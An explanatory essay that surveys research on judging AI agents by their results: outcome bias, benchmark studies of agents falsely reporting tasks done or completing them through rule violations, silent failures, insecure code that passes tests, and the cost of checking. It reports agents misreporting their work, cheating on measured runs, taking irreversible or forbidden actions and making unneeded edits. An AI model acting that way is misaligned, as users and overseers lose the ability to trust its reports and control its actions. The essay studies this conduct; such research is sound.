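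The participants rated the robot's trustworthiness four times on a seven-point scale. Just after the detour began, the robot that explained itself scored 1.2 points higher than the silent one, because trust in the silent robot had dropped. By the end this gap had narrowed to 0.8 points, half the 1.6-point gap between robots that succeeded and robots that failed. A silent robot that succeeded finished about 0.8 points above one that explained itself and failed, although with 20 people in each of these groups the difference could easily be due to chance.

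Kox and colleagues expected an explanation to reduce the loss of trust after a failed mission. They found no sign that it did, since the outcome changed trust by about the same amount with or without an explanation. An experiment of this size could miss a modest reduction, but the outcome clearly still mattered to participants who were given a good explanation.

### When the result is fair evidence

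Baron and Hershey think that using results is sometimes legitimate, and their account of when helps to show whether these participants were biased against the robot that failed. They distinguish *actor information*, which only the decision maker has, *judge information*, which only the person judging has, and *joint information*, which both have. The result is usually judge information, since the decision maker couldn't have known it in advance.

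A result is fair evidence about a decision when the decision maker had information the judge can't see. If a judge doesn't know what odds a surgeon faced, a patient's death makes it more likely that the odds were poor and that the surgeon should have known. A judge who knows only the result can reasonably start by assuming that a disaster came from a bad decision, as in Baron and Hershey's example of space shuttle accidents. Results are especially useful when decision makers have a motive to mislead people about what they knew.

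People can also learn from results about the odds in similar cases. Drawing a red card from a deck with an unknown mix of red and black is a reason to expect more red cards. With an ordinary deck, the odds are already known, so drawing a red card and putting it back doesn't change what to expect next. Learning the odds helps with a series of similar decisions, but it can't make a past decision better or worse.

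The surgery question doesn't fully rule out the defence that people were using the result as evidence. A participant might assume that a real surgeon would know more about the patient than a few sentences can convey, and Toubia and colleagues' larger sample doesn't remove that possibility. In later instructions, Baron and Hershey told participants outright that there was no such extra knowledge, but they concede that participants may not have believed this. The defence is much less plausible for the roulette bets, because there is little a gambler could secretly know about a fair wheel.

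Brownback and Kuhn's game is the strongest test because the principals knew exactly what the helper had done and had to pass a quiz on the rules before playing. Someone could still defend the punishments as a policy, since Baron and Hershey note that punishing people according to the harm that follows can set a clear precedent, even when the judge knows what those people knew. But that defense doesn't apply to the outsiders who guessed the helpers' average purchases. They were paid only for accuracy, and the result still made their guesses worse.

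The defence also fails for the principals in Ismagilova and Ploner's study. They knew how much money had gone into the risky investment, and chance decided the return, so they could learn nothing more about the choice from it.

In the robot study, by contrast, the robot took the riverbed route because it had judged the river to be dry. The quicksand showed that it was wrong, so a careful judge should think less of its ability. To find outcome bias, the experiment would need a robot that read the ground correctly and failed for an unrelated reason, such as a helicopter arriving early.

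Most users of AI agents are more like the robot's teammates than like Brownback and Kuhn's principals, because they can't see the steps and the agent's report may be wrong. It is therefore reasonable, not biased, for a traveller to trust the flight agent less after a promised refund fails to arrive.

The traveller might still react too strongly. Baron and Hershey suspect that people give results too much weight even when results are relevant, but their experiments don't test this, because the results in them deserved no weight at all. To test it with AI agents, researchers would have to set how often the agent makes mistakes and how often those mistakes show in the results, calculate how much a good or bad result should change a person's trust, and compare that with how much it does.

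Outcome bias in the strict sense becomes possible once the user can see what the agent did. Suppose the traveller reads the trace and finds that the agent cancelled the old ticket before buying the new one. If the traveller shrugs because a seat was still available, but would have been furious if the last one had gone, the result is changing a judgment that the traveller could have made from the trace alone. When a decision turns out badly, Baron and Hershey suggest reviewing it from the decision maker's point of view at the time. The traveller would need to do this after a success, but people rarely hold inquiries into successes, as Baron and Hershey point out about public policy.

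## How often does a task reported as done hide an error?

In the earlier example, the traveller's quick check missed 60% of flawed work, but that figure was invented. Several research groups have measured how often finished tasks hide errors. Two of them used simulated customer service, where a program can compare what the agent told the customer with what happened.

The flight agent's report of a refund claim that didn't exist was a *false success*. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) gives a similar example of an airline agent that tells a customer a $686 refund has gone to their card, although the airline's database has no record of it. In a *corrupt success*, the end state is right but the steps or the report are not. *Beyond Task Completion* (Cao, Driouich and Thomas, 2026) describes an agent that moved a customer to the right flight but said it left at 5 p.m. instead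 of 11 p.m. A program that checks only the final database will catch the missing refund but not the wrong departure time.

### Tasks that were never done

Advani analysed 9,876 runs from the public leaderboard of tau2-bench, a test in which agents handle requests from simulated customers of an airline, an online shop and a telecom company. The agents ran on eight models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro. After each run, a program checked whether the simulated systems had ended up in the state the task called for, and in 1,730 runs they had not.

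Advani searched the closing messages of these failed runs for set phrases to find out what the agents had told the customers. Phrases such as "successfully" or "all set" counted as a claim of success, while "I cannot" or an offer to transfer the customer to a human counted as an honest failure. Messages with both kinds of wording, or neither, counted as unclear. In a manual check of 200 messages, the human labels matched the automatic ones 91.5% of the time.

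| Business | Runs | Failures | False success | Honest failure | Unclear |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airline | 1,797 | 393 | 45% | 38% | 17% |
| Online shop | 4,029 | 895 | 47% | 28% | 24% |
| Telecom | 4,050 | 442 | 3% | 79% | 18% |

For the airline and the shop, almost half of the failures ended with a message that the work was done.

False successes made up 13% of GPT-5.2's failures, 30 to 35% for the two Claude models, and 79% for Qwen3-Max-Thinking. Qwen3-Max-Thinking writes out its reasoning before it answers, but this didn't help because it tended to produce reasons the action should have worked instead of checking whether it had. These are shares of failures, so a model with a high share could still mislead few customers if it rarely failed.

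### How far to believe a claim of success

When an agent reports that a task succeeded, the customer doesn't know whether that's true, so they need to know how often such reports are wrong.

For the airline, the agents falsely reported success in about 177 of the 393 failed runs (45%). If they also reported success in all 1,404 successful runs, 11% of their 1,581 claims of success were false. The same calculation gives about 12% for the shop and 0.4% for the telecom company.

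The airline agents completed 78% of their tasks. By Bayes' rule, a customer who knew this and then read a claim of success should have raised their confidence that the task was done from 78% to 89%.

The 11% is probably too low because it assumes that agents report every success as done. In some airline tasks the right response is to refuse, for example when the fare rules forbid a cancellation. An agent that refuses in such a case has succeeded without claiming to have done anything. If only 70% of the successful runs ended in a claim of success, the share of false claims would be 15%. It would also be about 15% if all the unclear messages were false claims. However, the manual check confirmed only 92 of 100 messages labelled as false successes, and correcting for this would lower the 11% to about 10%.

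A bigger uncertainty is how well the tasks represent real customers' requests. People wrote the tasks to test agents, and a real airline may get a larger share of easy requests.

### Why telecom was different

In the telecom tasks, which include fixing problems with a customer's device, the simulated customer can check the agent's work independently, so an agent that announces a repair may hear straight away that the phone still doesn't work. This could explain why telecom agents made so few false claims, but Advani presents it only as a hypothesis. Telecom is the only one of the three businesses tested where the customer can check this way, it had just 15 false successes, and it differs from the other two in other ways.

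The phrase search may also explain part of the difference, since much of the list concerns bookings, orders and refunds. An agent that wrongly said the internet was working again might not have used any of the listed phrases. But this can't explain the whole difference, because even if every unclear telecom message were a false claim, false successes would make up 21% of telecom failures, less than half the share in the other two businesses.

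### Why model judges missed the false claims

Companies with thousands of agent conversations a day can't read them all, so they often have another language model judge whether the agent completed the task in each one. Advani tested five models as judges, with several sets of instructions, on a sample of about 300 runs.

One way to score a judge is to measure how often it is more suspicious of a randomly chosen false success than of a randomly chosen real one. Guessing would get this right half the time, and the best judge, Claude Sonnet 4.5, got it right 64% of the time. (This measure is called AUROC and is usually written as a decimal, here 0.64.) Sonnet did no better, at 63%, when Advani gave the judges the full task specification, including the actions the agent should have taken.

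The judges seem to have taken confident language as evidence of success. Advani also paired false successes with honest failures, and in at least 70% of the pairs the judges were more suspicious of the agent that admitted failing. Deleting the closing message before the judge read the conversation raised Sonnet's score only from 58% to 64%.

Advani got better results with much simpler classifiers, which use only how often words and pairs of words appear in a conversation, with extra weight for the less common ones. On tasks that were not in their training data, they picked out the false success about 83% of the time. If people reviewed the 10% of conversations ranked most suspicious, they would find 72% of the false successes using a classifier's ranking and 13% using the best judge's. Half the conversations the classifier flagged would be false alarms.

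The classifiers had an advantage because they learned from examples with known outcomes. A language model normally treats "your refund has been processed" as a sign that the refund went through. A classifier starts without that assumption and can learn that such wording often accompanies a failure in these conversations.

Part of this success could be circular. Advani had used phrases like "has been" and "successfully" to decide which failures counted as false successes, so a classifier might just learn to detect those phrases. Advani checked for this by removing the 30 most informative words and phrases, and separately by hiding the closing message. Neither made much difference. But when a classifier trained on airline conversations was tested on shop conversations, or the reverse, its score fell to about 69%. It had mostly learned what false successes look like in one business, and it did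 not check whether a refund existed.

All five judges date from 2025 or earlier, so current models may do better. The study shows only that these five language models did the job badly, even with detailed instructions.

### Agents that report on themselves

Advani repeated the analysis on AppWorld, a test in which agents use simulated apps for email, shopping, payments and music. These agents ran on older models such as GPT-4o and GPT-4-Turbo, so the rates are weak evidence about current agents. The test is still useful because the agent records "success" or "fail" in a database when it finishes, so the analysis doesn't depend on a list of phrases. A program then checks whether the agent was right.

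The agent reported success in 1,425 (76%) of the 1,879 failed runs in which it recorded a verdict. That share fell from 88% on the easiest tasks to 70% on the hardest. Language-model judges did no better, with the best scoring 54%, barely above chance.

The 76% covers only the two agent designs that sometimes recorded a failure. Two others recorded "success" every time they finished, regardless of the result, so their reports gave no evidence of whether a task had succeeded.

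Agents can also make the opposite mistake and report that they held back when they didn't. In *AGENTABSTAIN*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested 17 models on tasks that an agent should refuse or ask about. In some cases, the agent took an irreversible step and then said it had declined. In a related case, agents cancelled a customer's flight, found no suitable replacement, and only then told the customer, truthfully but too late to help, that the rebooking had failed.

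### Tasks done by the wrong steps

Advani looked for hidden errors among failures. Cao and colleagues looked for them among successes, using tau-bench, the predecessor of tau2-bench. They ran agents built on GPT-5, Kimi-K2-Thinking and Mistral-Large-3 through its airline and retail tasks, four times each, and checked every run for four kinds of consistency:

- Did what the agent told the customer match the data it had looked up? One agent quoted a total of $282 when the data implied $542.
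- Did what the agent said about the company's rules match the written rules? One agent invented a 48-hour window for free cancellation.
- Did the agent's actions follow the rules? One agent changed a flight's destination, which the airline forbids.
- Did the agent do what it said it would? Some agents agreed to cancel a booking or transfer a customer and then didn't.

They also checked whether the agent had respected the customer's stated wishes and answered the customer's direct questions. A run that reached the right end state but failed any of the six checks counted as a corrupt success.

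| Agent's model | Tasks | Successes | Successes without a violation | Share of successes that were corrupt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | Retail | 79% | 58% | 27% |
| GPT-5 | Airline | 60% | 44% | 27% |
| Kimi-K2-Thinking | Retail | 61% | 27% | 56% |
| Kimi-K2-Thinking | Airline | 48% | 30% | 38% |
| Mistral-Large-3 | Retail | 68% | 16% | 76% |
| Mistral-Large-3 | Airline | 40% | 9% | 78% |

A shop that judged by results alone would choose Mistral over Kimi because Mistral completed more retail tasks, even though Kimi completed more without a violation. Counting violations as failures also lowers consistency. GPT-5 succeeded on all four attempts at 58% of the retail tasks, but it succeeded on all four without any violation at only 24%.

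Some of these violations could do real damage without showing up in the final database. In one case, an airline customer claimed to be a Gold member and demanded compensation. The GPT-5 agent looked up her account, which listed her as a regular member, but then passed her to a human colleague with a note that described her as a Gold member and asked for an exception. The task required the agent to leave the database unchanged, and it did, so the benchmark scored the run as a success. A colleague who trusted the note could have given her compensation she wasn't entitled to.

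Other violations are minor, such as transferring a customer to a human when the agent could have handled the request. Cao and colleagues count every violation equally, so the 27 to 78% is the share of successes with at least one violation of any kind. The share with a violation that would harm a customer must be lower.

### Can the judge and the benchmark be trusted?

Cao and colleagues used a language model, GPT-5, as the judge for the six checks, which seems risky given how badly Advani's judges performed. GPT-5 was also one of the agents under test, so it may have judged its own work too leniently.

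To check the judge, the researchers read all 131 airline runs that it had labelled as corrupt successes. They agreed with it on 30 of 32 runs for GPT-5, 34 of 36 for Kimi and 60 of 63 for Mistral. This judge had an easier job than Advani's because it had the company's policy, the expected outcome and the full conversation. It also had to identify the turn where something went wrong, which gave a person a specific claim to check.

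The researchers manually reviewed only runs that the judge had flagged. They found few false positives, but the review doesn't show how many violations the judge missed, so the true share of corrupt successes could be higher. They reviewed every flagged run only for the airline, so the retail figures depend more on the judge.

The benchmark also had faults. In one task, a customer wanted to cancel a ticket, which the airline's rules didn't allow. The agent correctly refused, found her a new flight instead, and asked her to confirm the booking. The simulated customer said yes and ended the conversation in the same message, so the agent never had a chance to book. The benchmark counted this as a success because the database hadn't changed. Booking the flight, which the rules allowed and the customer wanted, would have counted as a failure.

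Early endings like this also produced some of the apparent violations. In four of the 14 Mistral runs where the agent seemed not to do what it had promised, the simulator had ended the conversation. The researchers say that such cases are few, but they affect the counts of both successes and corrupt successes.

Combining the two studies gives a rough idea of what an airline customer faces. Suppose 100 customers are each told that their task is done. On Advani's figures, about 11 of the tasks are not done. If 27% of the other 89 are corrupt successes, as with GPT-5, that is another 24, which leaves about 65 customers whose task was done without violations. This is only an illustration, because the studies used different agents and different versions of the test. With an agent like Mistral's, far fewer customers would have a task done without violations.

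### Newer models under temptation

*Trust and Task Completion in the World of Consumer AI Agents* (Olieslagers, Pujol and colleagues, 2026) tested more recent models than these studies did, using personal errands in a simulated world of businesses and acquaintances. Some tasks contained a trap. For example, the user says "see what Dana thinks" about a draft the user hasn't approved, and the agent should ask before sending Dana anything.

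| Model with basic instructions | Reached the goal | Reached the goal without a violation |
|---|---|---|
| GLM 5.3 Flash | 77% | 48% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 82% | 66% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 73% | 56% |

So roughly a fifth of Claude Opus 5.5's successes on these tasks came with a violation, and nearly two-fifths of GLM 5.3 Flash's did.

These figures come from researchers at Wajo AI, which makes a competing assistant, and the paper's main claim is that this assistant does better than the plain models. The researchers reviewed the violations their graders had flagged and judged just under half to be clear harms. The rest were debatable, or were errors by the graders or the test software. Every task also contained a trap, so the rates would be lower on ordinary errands. Still, the results suggest that corrupt success hasn't disappeared with newer models.

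### Silent failures in a working system

Benchmarks can measure how often a task reported as done hides an error because every task has a known right answer. Tasks in daily use usually don't come with one, so an error can go unnoticed for a long time. In *When Errors Become Narratives*, Wu (2026) documents 22 silent failures over eight weeks in one working system, a personal assistant that runs about 40 scheduled jobs and sends its owner the results. The failures stayed hidden for between 13 hours and 60 days. The one that stayed hidden longest was a repeatedly failing backup to an external drive.

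The system had 4,286 automated tests and 827 other checks, and nearly all of them passed during most of the incidents. About 70% of the failures were found when a person read the output and noticed something odd. Sixty-seven of the checks were themselves failing silently, because for months they had been running empty code, which always passed.

In one incident, a faulty character in scraped text caused a request to fail, and the error messages ended up in the notes a language model was meant to summarise. The model wrote a confident analysis of a "platform crisis" at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and the system sent it to the owner as a routine report. In another incident, the call to the model for a weekly review failed, and a backup program filled the review with leftover headings. The system's status file recorded that the model had done its work, and the review looked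 plausible enough that the failure went unnoticed for weeks.

Wu's record can't provide a failure rate because it doesn't include the number of jobs that ran without a problem. It also leaves out any failure that nobody has found yet, so the failures that went unnoticed longest may be missing. Wu runs the system, and the AI model Claude helped build it, helped write the incident reports and drafted the paper. No outsider classified the incidents. The record is best read as a set of well-described examples of how errors stay hidden.

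### Code that passes its tests

A program can run tests on an agent's code automatically, which makes software seem like a good case for judging by results, but tests only cover what someone thought to test. Bai, Waseem and colleagues (2026), in *When Passing Tests Hides Vulnerabilities*, gave 150 security-related programming tasks to seven agent systems and looked for code that passed the available tests but was insecure.

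They confirmed 170 such cases in 1,030 runs, or 17%. Some of the other runs failed the tests, so the share must be higher among code that looked successful. In 82 cases the agent left out a protection that the task called for, in 36 it added one that was too weak, and in 52 it introduced a new weakness.

In one task, the agent had to repair code that built a system command from a user's input, which could let an attacker run their own commands. The agent limited the input's length and renamed some variables but left the dangerous command in place. The tests used only harmless inputs, so the code passed. Several of the systems had a second agent review the code, and in the most common patterns the reviewer let the weakness through.

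All seven systems ran on GPT-4o-mini, a small and now old model. Bai and colleagues also chose some of the tasks to find more examples of particular weaknesses, so the 17% doesn't estimate how often agents write insecure code in general. A stronger model would probably make fewer of these mistakes, but its insecure code would still pass a test that includes no malicious input.

### Tools that return wrong data

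An agent can also work carefully, report honestly and still be wrong because a tool gave it bad data. Suppose an agent asks a scientific database how many samples are human and come from the liver, but gets the name of the species filter slightly wrong. Some databases return an error. Others ignore the filter they don't recognise, count all the liver samples and return that number with a success code.

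In *Invariant-Aware Harness Enforcement to Protect LLM Agents from Silent API Failures*, Dip, Ouyang and Motlhabi (2026) tested how 15 public research databases handled plausible mistakes of this kind. Eleven failed silently on at least one, and in the worst case the count was 691 times too large. They then built their own test database with similar faults. Agents running on seven open models gave a wrong count in 74.0% of runs with a fault, and agents running on three GPT-5.6 models did so in 70.2%.

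These percentages apply only when a fault is present, and the study doesn't show how often agents run into one in normal use. They do show that an agent rarely stops a faulty tool's error from reaching the user. In some runs, the researchers attached a warning that the result had failed a consistency check. The open-model agents still reported the suspect number in 64.4% of those runs, although they expressed less confidence in it.

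A trace wouldn't necessarily reveal the error, because a reader would see a sensible request and a normal-looking answer. Finding the error takes further requests to the database, such as counting the non-human liver samples and checking that the human and non-human counts add up to the total.

### When a measurement counts cheating

Corrupt successes can also distort the scores used to compare agents. METR measures an agent's *time horizon*, which is how long a skilled human would need for tasks that the agent has a 50% chance of completing. In June 2026 it estimated this for GPT-5.6 Sol, which had cheated in some of its runs. The time horizon was 11.3 hours, 71 hours, or more than 270 hours, depending on how METR counted those runs. Counting them as successes rather than failures raises the figure.

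## Which results can a person check after handing over the work?

When an agent reports work as done, some errors are easier to discover than others. An airline customer who is wrongly told that a refund is on its way will find out when no money arrives. But a company that accepts code with a security hole may never discover the hole unless someone attacks.

### Search, experience and credence

Economists classify products by whether and when buyers can judge their quality. *Advertising as Information* (Nelson, 1974) restates a distinction Nelson drew in 1970 between search and experience qualities. A buyer can judge *search qualities*, such as the style of a dress, by inspection before buying, but can judge *experience qualities*, such as the taste of canned tuna, only after buying. *Free Competition and the Optimal Amount of Fraud* (Darby and Karni, 1973) added what economists now call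 *credence goods*, which the buyer may be unable to judge even after using them.

Car repair is the standard example of a credence good. *Competitive Equilibrium Fraud in Markets for Credence-Goods* (Chiu and Karni, 2020) explains that the customer can usually tell whether a repair was enough to fix the problem, but not whether it was necessary. *On Doctors, Mechanics, and Computer Specialists* (Dulleck and Kerschbamer, 2006) quotes the common advice to ask the mechanic to put the replaced part in the trunk. The old part is evidence that the mechanic replaced something, and a customer who knows what a worn part looks like can also see whether it needed replacing. Economists worry about credence goods mainly because sellers can profit from the customer's ignorance, but a user can be just as ignorant about the work of an agent that gains nothing from an error.

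With an AI agent, the equivalent of buying is accepting the result. Most results have qualities of all three kinds:

| Result | The user can check before accepting | Shows up in use | May never show up |
|---|---|---|---|
| An item in a shopping basket | Product, size and price | Poor fit, early wear | A better offer elsewhere |
| Working code | Whether it runs on a few examples | Bugs that users run into | A security hole that nobody attacks |
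| A literature search that claims to be complete | Whether the listed papers exist and are relevant | A missing paper that a colleague mentions | The other missing papers |
| A report that nothing was found | Very little | The thing turns up later | The thing exists but never turns up |

A user can easily check a shopping basket only if the agent stops before paying. If the agent has already paid, the user can still see that an item is the wrong size, but has to return it.

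Tuna buyers also have an advantage over users of agents, because cans of the same brand are much alike. *ForgeSystem* (2026), which proposes that agents make products to order, points out that each product may be the first of its kind, so evidence of its quality can't build up through widespread use.

### Omissions

A user can quickly check what an agent found, but not what it missed. Suppose an agent searches a 300-page contract for a clause on early termination. If it finds one, it can give the page number, and the user can check it in a minute. If it finds nothing, it has no page to give. If 20 out of 100 such contracts contain the clause and the agent misses it in 30% of those, it will report "nothing found" for 86 contracts and be wrong about 6 of them, or 7%. Someone would have to read all 86 to find those 6.

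A second search can give a rough idea of how much is missing. Suppose one literature search finds 40 relevant papers, another finds 30, and 24 papers are on both lists. The second search found 60% of the first list, so its 30 papers are probably about 60% of all the relevant papers, which puts the total at about 50. The two lists together contain 46, so about four are missing from both. This works only if the searches are independent. Two agents running on the same model may well miss the same papers, and then the estimate will be too low.

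Another solution is to make the agent report what it didn't change. *Testing with Coding Agents* (2026) compared software changes made with and without agents, and found that those made with agents were less likely to update or delete existing tests. A reviewer sees the new tests an agent has written, but nothing draws attention to an old test that now needs changing. The paper suggests that agents list the existing tests that run the changed code and state whether they updated them.

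### Side effects

The students who asked OpenClaw for a schedule had no reason to look for a new file in their folder. Users know what they asked for, but they can't list everything else an agent might have touched.

Software developers can see what an agent changed, because their tools list every changed line, but they still have to work out whether each change was needed. *Fixed or Deleted?* (2026) asked coding agents to review and fix five changes that were already correct, so the best response was to leave the code alone. Each of three models made 25 attempts. Claude Haiku 4.5 edited the code in 16 of them and Sonnet 5.5 in all 25. Fable 5.1 made unnecessary edits in 20 and deleted the feature in the other 5. A user who reads that the agent "reviewed and fixed" the code can't tell from that report whether it needed fixing. When the agents worked with a separate automated checker, which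 reported nothing that needed fixing, they left the code alone in all 75 attempts.

Side effects are also hard to include in a benchmark. *ClawBench* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 153 everyday tasks, such as purchases and job applications, on real websites. The researchers' software blocked the final request that would have placed the order or sent the form. A language model then judged the run, using that request and a human's completed version of the task. This sensibly checks an order without buying anything, but the researchers had to leave out tasks whose side effects they couldn't contain by blocking one request, including those with a chain of irreversible steps. An agent's score on the remaining tasks is weak evidence of how it would behave on the ones they left out.

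### Judgments that need an expert

Experts can easily check some qualities of a result that other people can't check at all. Dulleck and Kerschbamer cite a Swiss study in which the average person was a third more likely to have one of seven major operations than a physician or a member of a physician's family. Perhaps this is because physicians recognise unnecessary surgery, but their families may also differ from other people in health or in how they feel about operations.

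In programming, the people who gain most from handing over work to an agent may be the least able to check it. *Humans are Missing from AI Coding Agent Research* (2026) cites a survey in which less experienced developers reported both the highest productivity gains from coding agents and the most trouble reviewing the agents' work.

Such a developer might also ask the agent to write tests. But according to the same paper, tests are no longer independent evidence if AI writes both the tests and the code. An agent that misunderstands the request can write code that does the wrong thing and a test that checks for that same wrong behavior.

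### Goals the user hadn't settled

Suppose a user asks for a good hotel near a conference. The agent books one next door, and the user realises only then that they would rather walk 20 minutes and sleep somewhere quiet. Checking the booking against the original request would reveal no error. Users of Magentic-UI, an experimental web agent, also changed their standards as they judged its work.

A person can settle the standards first, but it takes a lot of effort. According to The Context's *FrontierCode* (2026), Cognition, a company that sells a coding agent, had maintainers of 36 open-source projects (the people who decide which changes to accept) turn what they look for into grading criteria for its benchmark. Cognition says each task took more than 40 hours, which is more time than anyone would spend setting standards for a hotel booking.

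### How much is a check worth?

Suppose 5% of an agent's results are wrong, each error costs the user $500, and a check catches 60% of errors. In 100 tasks, the agent makes 5 errors and the check catches 3, which saves $1,500. That is $15 per task, so the check is worth up to $15. A person whose time is worth $60 an hour should spend no more than 15 minutes on it. In general:

value of a check = share of results that are wrong × share of errors the check catches × cost of an error

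This assumes that the user catches the error in time to avoid the whole loss, that fixing it is free, and that the check never raises a false alarm. If each fix costs $100, the check is worth only $12. If it also flags 10% of correct results, and each false alarm takes $20 worth of time to dismiss, its value falls to about $10.

With credence qualities, the problem is that an affordable check may catch few of the errors. If errors cost an average of $25 per task and an affordable check catches only 5% of them, the check is worth $1.25, and the user may reasonably skip it. The work is still risky, because the user has no cheap way to reduce that $25.

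### When checking costs as much as the task

For some tasks, such as a literature search, the only thorough check is to do the work again. Suppose a person can do such a task without mistakes for $80 of their time, and an agent can do it for $2. A full check also costs $80, so using the agent and checking everything costs $82, which is more than doing the task without the agent.

The user could also accept the work unchecked. With the same 5% error rate and $500 cost per error, this costs $27 per task on average, including the cost of errors. A partial check that costs $10 and catches 60% of errors brings the total down to $22. The best option depends on how much an error costs. Above $1,560 per error, doing the task by hand is cheaper than accepting the agent's work unchecked. Above $3,400, it is also cheaper than the partial check.

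All of these figures depend on knowing the error rate, which a user can estimate by thoroughly checking a random few results.

In software, checking an agent's work can take more effort than checking a person's. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations, in which human reviewers went through 11.8% more rounds for AI-generated code than for human-written code. Many projects give part of this job to other agents. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026) looked at 33,596 pull requests (proposed code changes) that agents had submitted to popular projects. Only about 39% had a recorded review. Agents alone had reviewed 59% of those, and humans alone 10%. Some maintainers may have read the code without leaving a comment, so the amount of human checking could be higher.

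A review that seems to come from a person may have been done by AI agents. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026) examined one project in which 220 of 283 pull requests from agents had a comment from the maintainer's account saying that a crew of AI agents had done the review. Advani found that language models were poor judges of whether an agent had finished its task, which is a reason not to count such a review as equal to a person's.

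### Code that passes the tests but isn't good enough

Automatic tests take little effort to run, so it matters how closely their results match the judgment of someone who would have to maintain the code. The best evidence is METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026). SWE-bench Verified is a benchmark of 500 real problems from open-source projects, with tests to determine whether an agent has solved each one. METR asked four maintainers from three of these projects to review 296 AI-written pull requests, most of which had passed the tests. The maintainers weren't told which changes came from AI.

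The maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the models' pull requests that passed the tests, even after METR adjusted for inconsistency in the maintainers' decisions. To make this adjustment, METR also showed them 47 human-written changes that the projects had already merged, and they accepted only 68% of these. METR therefore divided each model's acceptance rate by 68%, so a model with 34% of its changes accepted scored 50%. On this adjusted scale, the models scored on average 24 percentage points higher on the tests than with the maintainers. Without the adjustment, the gap was 35 points.

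Some of the rejected code was badly written or ignored the project's standards, but the tests weren't written to judge style. Other code broke other parts of the software or didn't solve the problem at all. The tests are supposed to catch both of those failures, and in these cases they didn't.

METR's time horizons also depend heavily on the choice of judge. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a horizon of about 50 minutes based on the tests and 8 minutes based on the maintainers' decisions. The exact figures are uncertain because the benchmark's tasks cover a narrow range of lengths.

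METR doesn't claim that the agents were incapable of writing acceptable code. The agents had one attempt and no feedback, while human developers usually get comments and try again. The newest model in the study was Sonnet 4.5, so current models may do better. But the maintainers agreed to overlook missing tests, which made acceptance easier. In an earlier METR study of 18 tasks, *Research Update* (2025), poor test coverage was one reason working code often wasn't ready to use.

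Tests can also reject solutions that work. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise*, an audit of coding benchmarks, warns that tests taken from real projects can be too strict, because developers wrote them to check one particular solution. METR looked for such tests in a small sample and found them in only 1 of 27 problems.

A maintainer's decision alone doesn't show how well the agent did either, according to *Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?* (2026), a manual study of 717 pull requests. Some rejections had no recorded reason or resulted from the way a project was run, and some successful changes relied heavily on human feedback or fixes. *Merged, Not Measured* found that in projects that received pull requests from both agents and people, reviewers approved 35% of the agents' requests and 53% of the people's. The agents' work may have been worse, or reviewers may have held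 it to a different standard.

### Research that runs but doesn't persuade

The gap between a result that works and one that is good enough is probably wider in research. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave two agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 the central question of one unpublished AI paper each. Each agent had six days, $3,000 to spend on the model, and further credit for experiments. The papers' original authors then graded the agents' work as if reviewing it for a leading conference.

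The agents did all the engineering. They fixed problems with rented computers, ran hundreds of experiments and produced complete papers. The researchers stepped in to repair a bug in OpenClaw, extend the deadline and ask for a more readable draft. The agents also supplied code to reproduce their results, and the researchers found no sign that they had hidden or misrepresented experiments. Both papers might well have passed a check of whether the code ran and the results were reported honestly.

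The original authors rejected both, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. They objected to hand-picked or artificial data and to conclusions that the experiments didn't support. One agent looked for signals inside a model that would show when its data had changed. After trying a few that didn't work, the agent concluded that no such signal was available, which the reviewer called "a huge leap".

The agents' papers also cited fewer sources than the originals, 36 against 69 for one question and 16 against 52 for the other. A reader with only the agent's paper couldn't have made this comparison. But both reviewers were impressed by the agents' literature reviews, so a shorter list doesn't necessarily mean that anything important was missing.

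AI reviewers caught many of the same faults. The agents' own reviewing program never recommended acceptance, but it listed the serious problems alongside many minor ones. The agents mostly responded by adding caveats. One outside reviewing tool recommended accepting early drafts, and both agents cited that verdict in their final reports. Kirgis and colleagues can't tell whether the stricter AI reviewers recognise good research, because those reviewers judged only two papers, both of them bad.

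Two papers are a very small sample. The reviewers knew that AI had written the papers, and may have preferred their own approach to the question. Expert reviewers also disagree. When two committees at the AI conference NeurIPS judged the same papers, they reached different decisions on about a quarter of them. But these two reviewers were confident, and neither paper came close to acceptance. The choice of model probably doesn't explain the result either, because a repeat of one experiment with GPT-5.6 Sol had most of the same problems.

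This kind of grading takes days, even for an expert who has already spent months on the question. Someone who gives an agent a question because they haven't studied it can't check the answer this way.

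## Do people learn an agent's reliability from feedback that is rare, late or missing?

A person who can't check a result when it arrives might still learn over time which jobs an agent does well. The traveller from the earlier example will eventually notice the missing refund, and can then check the agent's next claim more carefully. How much people learn this way depends on the feedback they get.

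The psychologist Robin Hogarth distinguishes *kind* learning environments from *wicked* ones. *The Two Settings of Kind and Wicked Learning Environments* calls an environment kind when the information in the setting where a person learns closely matches the information in the setting where they use what they learned, and wicked when it doesn't. The Learning Spy blog post *Is teaching a 'wicked' game?* (2015) describes the difference in terms of feedback, which is accurate and reliable in a kind environment and absent or biased in a wicked one. Weather forecasting is a kind environment, since a forecaster who predicts rain for tomorrow finds out tomorrow whether they were right. Delegating to an agent is often a wicked one, because the user learns from the failures they find out about and then has to judge work that may contain failures they never find out about.

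In a wicked environment, people can become more confident without getting better at judging. As an invented example, suppose a user believes they can tell from an agent's messages which results need checking. The agent does 100 tasks and gets 10 wrong. The user checks 10 results and accepts the other 90, but chooses no better than chance, so 9 of the accepted results are wrong. If the user discovers only 3 of those errors, they seem to have been right to accept 87 of the 90 results, or 97%. After 1,000 tasks, they have about 870 apparent successes to support their belief, though they still choose no better than chance.

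To find out whether they have the skill, the user would need to compare the error rate among the results they accepted with the rate among those they checked. Here both are 10%, so reading the messages didn't help. But the user can't make this comparison without checking some of the results that looked fine.

### When feedback is rare

A record of 20 tasks without an error is weak evidence that an agent is reliable overall, and even weaker evidence that it is reliable at any one part of the job. Suppose the traveller has the agent rebook 20 flights, but only two of the old tickets qualify for a refund. An agent that gets 30% of refund claims wrong has a 49% chance of getting both right. The traveller would then remember 20 successful rebookings but know almost nothing about how reliably the agent claims refunds.

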